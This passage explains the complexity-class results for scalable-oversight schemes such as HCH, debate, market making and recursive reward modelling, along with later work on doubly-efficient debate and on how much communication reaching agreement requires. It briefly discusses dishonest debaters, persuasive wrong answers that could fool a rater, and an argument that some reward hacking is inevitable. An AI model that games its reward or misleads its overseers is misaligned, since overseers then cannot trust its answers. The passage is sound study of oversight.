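| P | A program can solve them in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length | Is this list in alphabetical order? |
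| NP | Every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time | Can a courier visit all these towns within 500 kilometres? |
| PSPACE | A program can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player always win this game, which has a limited number of moves? |
| EXP | A program can solve them in a number of steps that grows exponentially | Does this program stop within N steps, where N is written in digits? |
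| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof, possibly of exponential length, that a program can check in exponential time | Is there any input that makes this program stop within N steps? |
| R | Some program always reaches the right answer eventually | Is this statement about adding whole numbers true? |

Hubinger assumes that H can solve any problem in P and nothing harder, that M can be arbitrarily powerful, and that H can consult M during training. A scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy that makes every loss-minimising model always answer correctly. H runs in polynomial time only because the work M does to answer H's questions isn't counted. H doesn't have to be able to check M's final answer, and trusts it because M is optimal.

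The results changed during 2020. Hubinger's overview of 11 proposals put approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling at NP. His next post raised both to PSPACE. A follow-up on 22 July raised both of them and weak HCH, the version in which people exchange only plain messages, to EXP.

| Scheme | Earlier results | Updated list |
|---|---|---|
| Copying H working alone | P | P |
| Debate | PSPACE | PSPACE |
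| Approval-based amplification | NP, then PSPACE | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | NP, then PSPACE | EXP |
| Imitative amplification, weak HCH | PSPACE | EXP |
| Market making | EXP | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP |
| Imitative amplification, strong HCH | R | R |
| Market making with pointers | R | R |

Every result in the table except the one for copying H is a lower bound: someone has found a strategy that reaches the class, but a better strategy might reach a larger one, as the changes in the table illustrate. The table is therefore not a ranking of the schemes. Hubinger was reasonably confident in his proofs but warned that he isn't a complexity theorist and that many of them are probably uglier than necessary.

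### Why debate reaches PSPACE

If Alice makes one argument and nobody replies, the judge can settle only problems in NP, where Alice supplies a proof and the judge checks it. If Bob can reply, the judge can also settle whether Alice has a move that Bob cannot answer. Each further turn adds another level of the polynomial hierarchy, and if the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE. This depends on perfect play, because the judge takes Bob's failure to refute Alice as evidence that nobody could.

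Suppose a program with a small memory runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and Alice claims that it ends with "yes". She writes down the full contents of its memory at the halfway point. Bob says which half contains an error, Alice writes down the contents at the middle of that half, and so on. After 100 challenges, they disagree about one step, which the judge checks. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) notes that debate resembles this kind of repeated splitting, which complexity theorists use to prove Savitch's theorem.

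Alice has to fit the whole memory into a statement, so this method fails for programs that use exponentially large memories. Cross-examination removes this limit by letting Bob ask saved copies of Alice about any memory cell at any step. The copies can't coordinate, so their answers amount to an exponentially long table that Alice fixed in advance. Bob only has to show the judge one entry that doesn't follow from the entries before it. The table can also include an exponentially long proof, which lets debate with cross-examination reach NEXP.

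### Running a program through HCH

In the proof for weak HCH, H simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. The machine reads a tape one cell at a time. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next.

In Hubinger's original proof, each question contains the whole tape. H carries out one step of the program, asks M what would happen from there, and repeats M's reply. Since H has to read the whole tape, the proof reaches only PSPACE. The follow-up proof reaches EXP because each question is about a single cell.

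Suppose that when the machine is in state A and reads a 1, it leaves the 1 in place, moves one cell left and enters state B. Someone asks H for the machine's state and the symbol it reads at step 3. H asks M three questions about step 2:

- What are the state and the symbol that the machine reads? (A and 1.)
- What symbol is one cell to the left? (0.)
- What symbol is one cell to the right? (1.)

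H applies the rule and answers that at step 3 the machine is in state B and reads a 0. If someone asks about a cell further away, H works out which way the machine moved and asks M what was in that cell at step 2. If the machine has just written in the cell, H works out the new symbol from the rule. At step 0, H answers directly, because the starting state is known and the tape is blank.

To answer the original question, H calculates an upper limit on how long the machine can run and asks for its state at that step. A machine that has finished stays in its final state, so the reply is "accept" or "reject". The tape and the running time may be exponentially large, but H only has to write down tape positions and step numbers, and a number as large as 2¹⁰⁰ has just 31 digits.

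Each question leads only to questions about an earlier step, so every chain of questions ends and the equation HCH = Amp(HCH) gives each question exactly one answer. The proof requires this uniqueness because it has to cover every optimal model.

The proof also shows how much training the optimum can require. As in the earlier argument that perfect copying leads to HCH, each extra level of subquestions takes one more round of training, and a question about step i has i levels below it. If the program runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, M needs more than 2¹⁰⁰ rounds of perfect copying before it answers the original question correctly. Copying errors, which reached 40 per cent after three levels in the earlier worst case, would make the result worthless long before that.

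In strong HCH, H can use pointers to the parts of the tape on either side of the current cell. H carries out one step, updates the pointers and passes them on without reading the contents they refer to. The tape can therefore be any length, so HCH can run any program that eventually stops, which means it reaches R. This assumes that nobody can tamper with the contents a pointer refers to.

### Approval, reward modelling and market making

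Hubinger's proof for approval-based amplification reduces approval to imitation. As in the border case described earlier, H rates M's answer only by how close it is to H's own, so H can use the same strategy as in weak HCH.

The proof for recursive reward modelling adds another reduction. It covers single-step tasks, assumes that the reward model predicts H's ratings perfectly, and has H rate closeness again. It therefore leaves out the rewards over many steps that distinguish recursive reward modelling from approval. The EXP entries for imitation, approval and reward modelling all rest on the same simulation of a Turing machine.

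These results show what approval can be made to do, but we can learn little from them about a rater who reads M's answer and judges how good it seems. A more ordinary use of approval reaches NP. H could give 2 points for a valid proof of "yes", 1 for the answer "no" and 0 for an invalid proof. An optimal M then gives a valid proof whenever one exists and otherwise answers "no", so H never has to work out the answer independently. Even this assumes that H checks proofs perfectly. If H is modelled as an algorithm that follows its strategy without mistakes, it can't be fooled by a persuasive wrong answer such as c, so this method of analysis can't measure the problem that makes approval risky.

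In market making, H ignores every argument that doesn't have a prescribed form, such as "the machine is in state B at step 3 because M predicts state A and symbol 1 at step 2". If M's prediction for step 3 is wrong, Adv can change it by giving the correct argument. Only a correct prediction is stable at step 0, and the same then follows for each later step in turn. For the original question, Adv names a step at which the machine has finished, so H doesn't need to know how long the program runs, although the follow-up proof for weak HCH shows that H can calculate a limit. At the optimum, M predicts correctly and Adv earns nothing, but M can't be wrong there because Adv could correct it.

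These proofs conflict with Hubinger's case for the safety of HCH, which depends on telling the people in the tree not to run arbitrary programs. In the proofs, they do run them, so his argument doesn't cover an HCH that reaches EXP or R this way. Anyone who wants to claim that HCH is both safe and this powerful needs to show that a more careful H can reach the same class, or else accept a weaker HCH.

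### The objection about unreachable optima

A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that these results expose a gap in the case for all such schemes. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P.
2. At their optimum, HCH, debate, market making and recursive reward modelling solve problems outside P.
3. Existing arguments for the safety of these schemes concern models at the optimum.

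If so, no trained model can reach the optimum, and existing arguments don't show that the models people could actually train are safe.

The commenter noted that premise 2 requires PSPACE to contain problems outside P, which almost all complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The follow-up removed this assumption for HCH, because EXP is known to contain problems outside P. The assumption is still needed for debate without cross-examination.

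Premise 1 is false if taken literally. As another commenter pointed out, an ordinary computer can solve problems outside P if it has enough time and memory. The objector meant that nobody can do so in practice as the problems get larger.

Shah argued that P was only a stand-in for whatever H can do. On this reading, premise 1 means that nobody can build a machine that solves problems H can't, which is much less plausible. The objector thought Hubinger meant P literally. Shah replied that the literal version also assumes that people can solve every problem in P. Combined with premise 1, that assumption would mean that no machine could ever solve a problem that people can't.

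Shah rejected the assumption about people. He can solve some small logic puzzles of a kind that is in NP and thought to be outside P, but he can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. Complexity classes describe how the work grows with the size of the problem, whereas what people can solve is limited by the time they have. Another commenter gave the example of estimating a wind turbine's efficiency. A fast program for this may exist even though nobody has written it, and an AI that found it would be more capable than its users without solving anything outside P.

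As for premise 3, Shah agreed that real models won't be optimal but still thought the optimum worth studying. He trusts a reinforcement learning algorithm more if it began as one that provably works under ideal conditions, even if developers later changed it to work in practice. Hubinger agreed that arguments about the optimum don't necessarily apply to real models. He didn't think this necessarily counted against the schemes, but said they need guarantees that hold away from the optimum. He described his proofs as something like analogies that help us see how powerful the schemes are in theory.

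Shah's replies weaken premise 1, but the objector's conclusion doesn't need it. The debate about the factors of RSA-2048 is an example. A perfect debater would factor the number and point out which of the opponent's two claims is false, but a real debater can't, so an argument that fails under perfect play can succeed in practice. The gap between the optimum and real models changes who wins as well as how many questions the models can answer.

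Shah also found the Turing-machine proofs less convincing than the original proof for debate, because nobody expects people in HCH to work by simulating Turing machines. The proof for debate relies on narrowing a disagreement down to one point, which is also why researchers hope real debates will favour honesty. Shah's preference seems right, because a proof is more useful as an analogy if its mechanism could also operate in a real system. However, RSA-2048 shows that this narrowing can fail.

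### Limiting the debaters' computation

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras answer part of the objection by dropping the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computation, which no debater we could build would have. In their protocols, the honest debater has a winning strategy that runs in polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computation, although training still has to find that strategy.

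The complexity results for debate treat human judgement as an oracle, which the protocol can question but not look inside. A single powerful prover, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but the proof requires the checker to rewrite the calculation as algebra, and nobody can do that with a person's judgement. Debate avoids this requirement because the debaters can narrow their dispute to one judgement and then ask the person about it.

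The drawback is that the debaters have to write out the full argument, which prover-estimator debate was later designed to avoid. Nayebi adds that debate requires the human oracle to be correct and unbiased, even when the debaters' computation is limited.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask instead how much of a debate the judge has to read. They represent a calculation as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her calculation or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's message and three of Alice's values: the output of that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most

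log₂ s + 3

bits. A circuit with about a million gates takes 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate.

The same method works for the judge's own reasoning. If deciding who won a debate takes a long calculation, Alice can write that out too, and Bob can point to the step where it goes wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra advice for each question length.

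The judge cannot read much less than this. The judge can choose each bit based on the bits already read, so each bit read at most doubles the number of paths the reading can take. A judge who reads ℓ bits in each debate can therefore draw on at most 2^ℓ different bits across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits, which is about 20 for a million input bits.

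These figures are encouraging about how much human time debate needs, but they come from a model with all-powerful debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. The debate may also be very long, because the figures include only what the judge reads. The number of bits also doesn't reflect how hard they are to judge, since "this step is valid" is one bit whether the step is a simple sum or a claim about economics.

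*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores whether the opponent is necessary. It extends doubly-efficient single-prover protocols to computations that query an oracle. Some of these protocols are secure against any cheating prover, and others only against cheating provers limited to polynomial time. They are consistent with the earlier black-box result, which rules out a general method for all of PSPACE but not methods for narrower classes. If single-prover protocols became practical, developers could avoid training a model to attack another model's answers, and so avoid the false criticisms that critics learned to make in recent debate experiments.

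### The cost of reaching agreement

Complexity classes describe which questions an optimal model could answer, but not how much communication that takes. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) measures this communication directly. N agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M objectives (M is a number here, not a model). For each objective, their estimates must end up within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ. Within this framework, the paper compares iterated amplification, which permits approximate agreement, with debate, which requires exact agreement.

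For some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of communication needs a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

M × N² × log(1/ε)

Even with unlimited computation, doubling the number of objectives doubles the number of bits needed, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, so developers should seek agreement on a small set of objectives.

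This is less of a barrier for a single person who oversees one model on one objective. With M = 1 and N = 2, the general bound grows only with log(1/ε), which is small. The bigger problem is D, the number of states a task can be in. Nayebi's method for reaching agreement needs on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages in this case, and a task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰.

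Nayebi also proves that a term proportional to D is unavoidable for methods in which the agents first construct a shared set of starting beliefs and each message changes those beliefs only gradually. Other methods might avoid it. The bounds describe the worst case, and a person and a model may not need to agree about every possible state. Agreement also doesn't make an answer right, since an assistant that persuades H of answer c has reached agreement with H.

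Nayebi argues that some reward hacking is inevitable when agents learn from a limited number of examples in a large task space, because the examples will miss some rare states where mistakes are very harmful. Overseers should therefore, on this argument, concentrate on the states that matter most for safety.

Researchers are still looking for guarantees that apply to models people can train. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, calls for formal guarantees and impossibility results for methods in which people or weaker systems supervise stronger ones. One of its open questions is when these methods have desirable equilibria. An answer would be most useful if it also covered models that only come close to an equilibrium.
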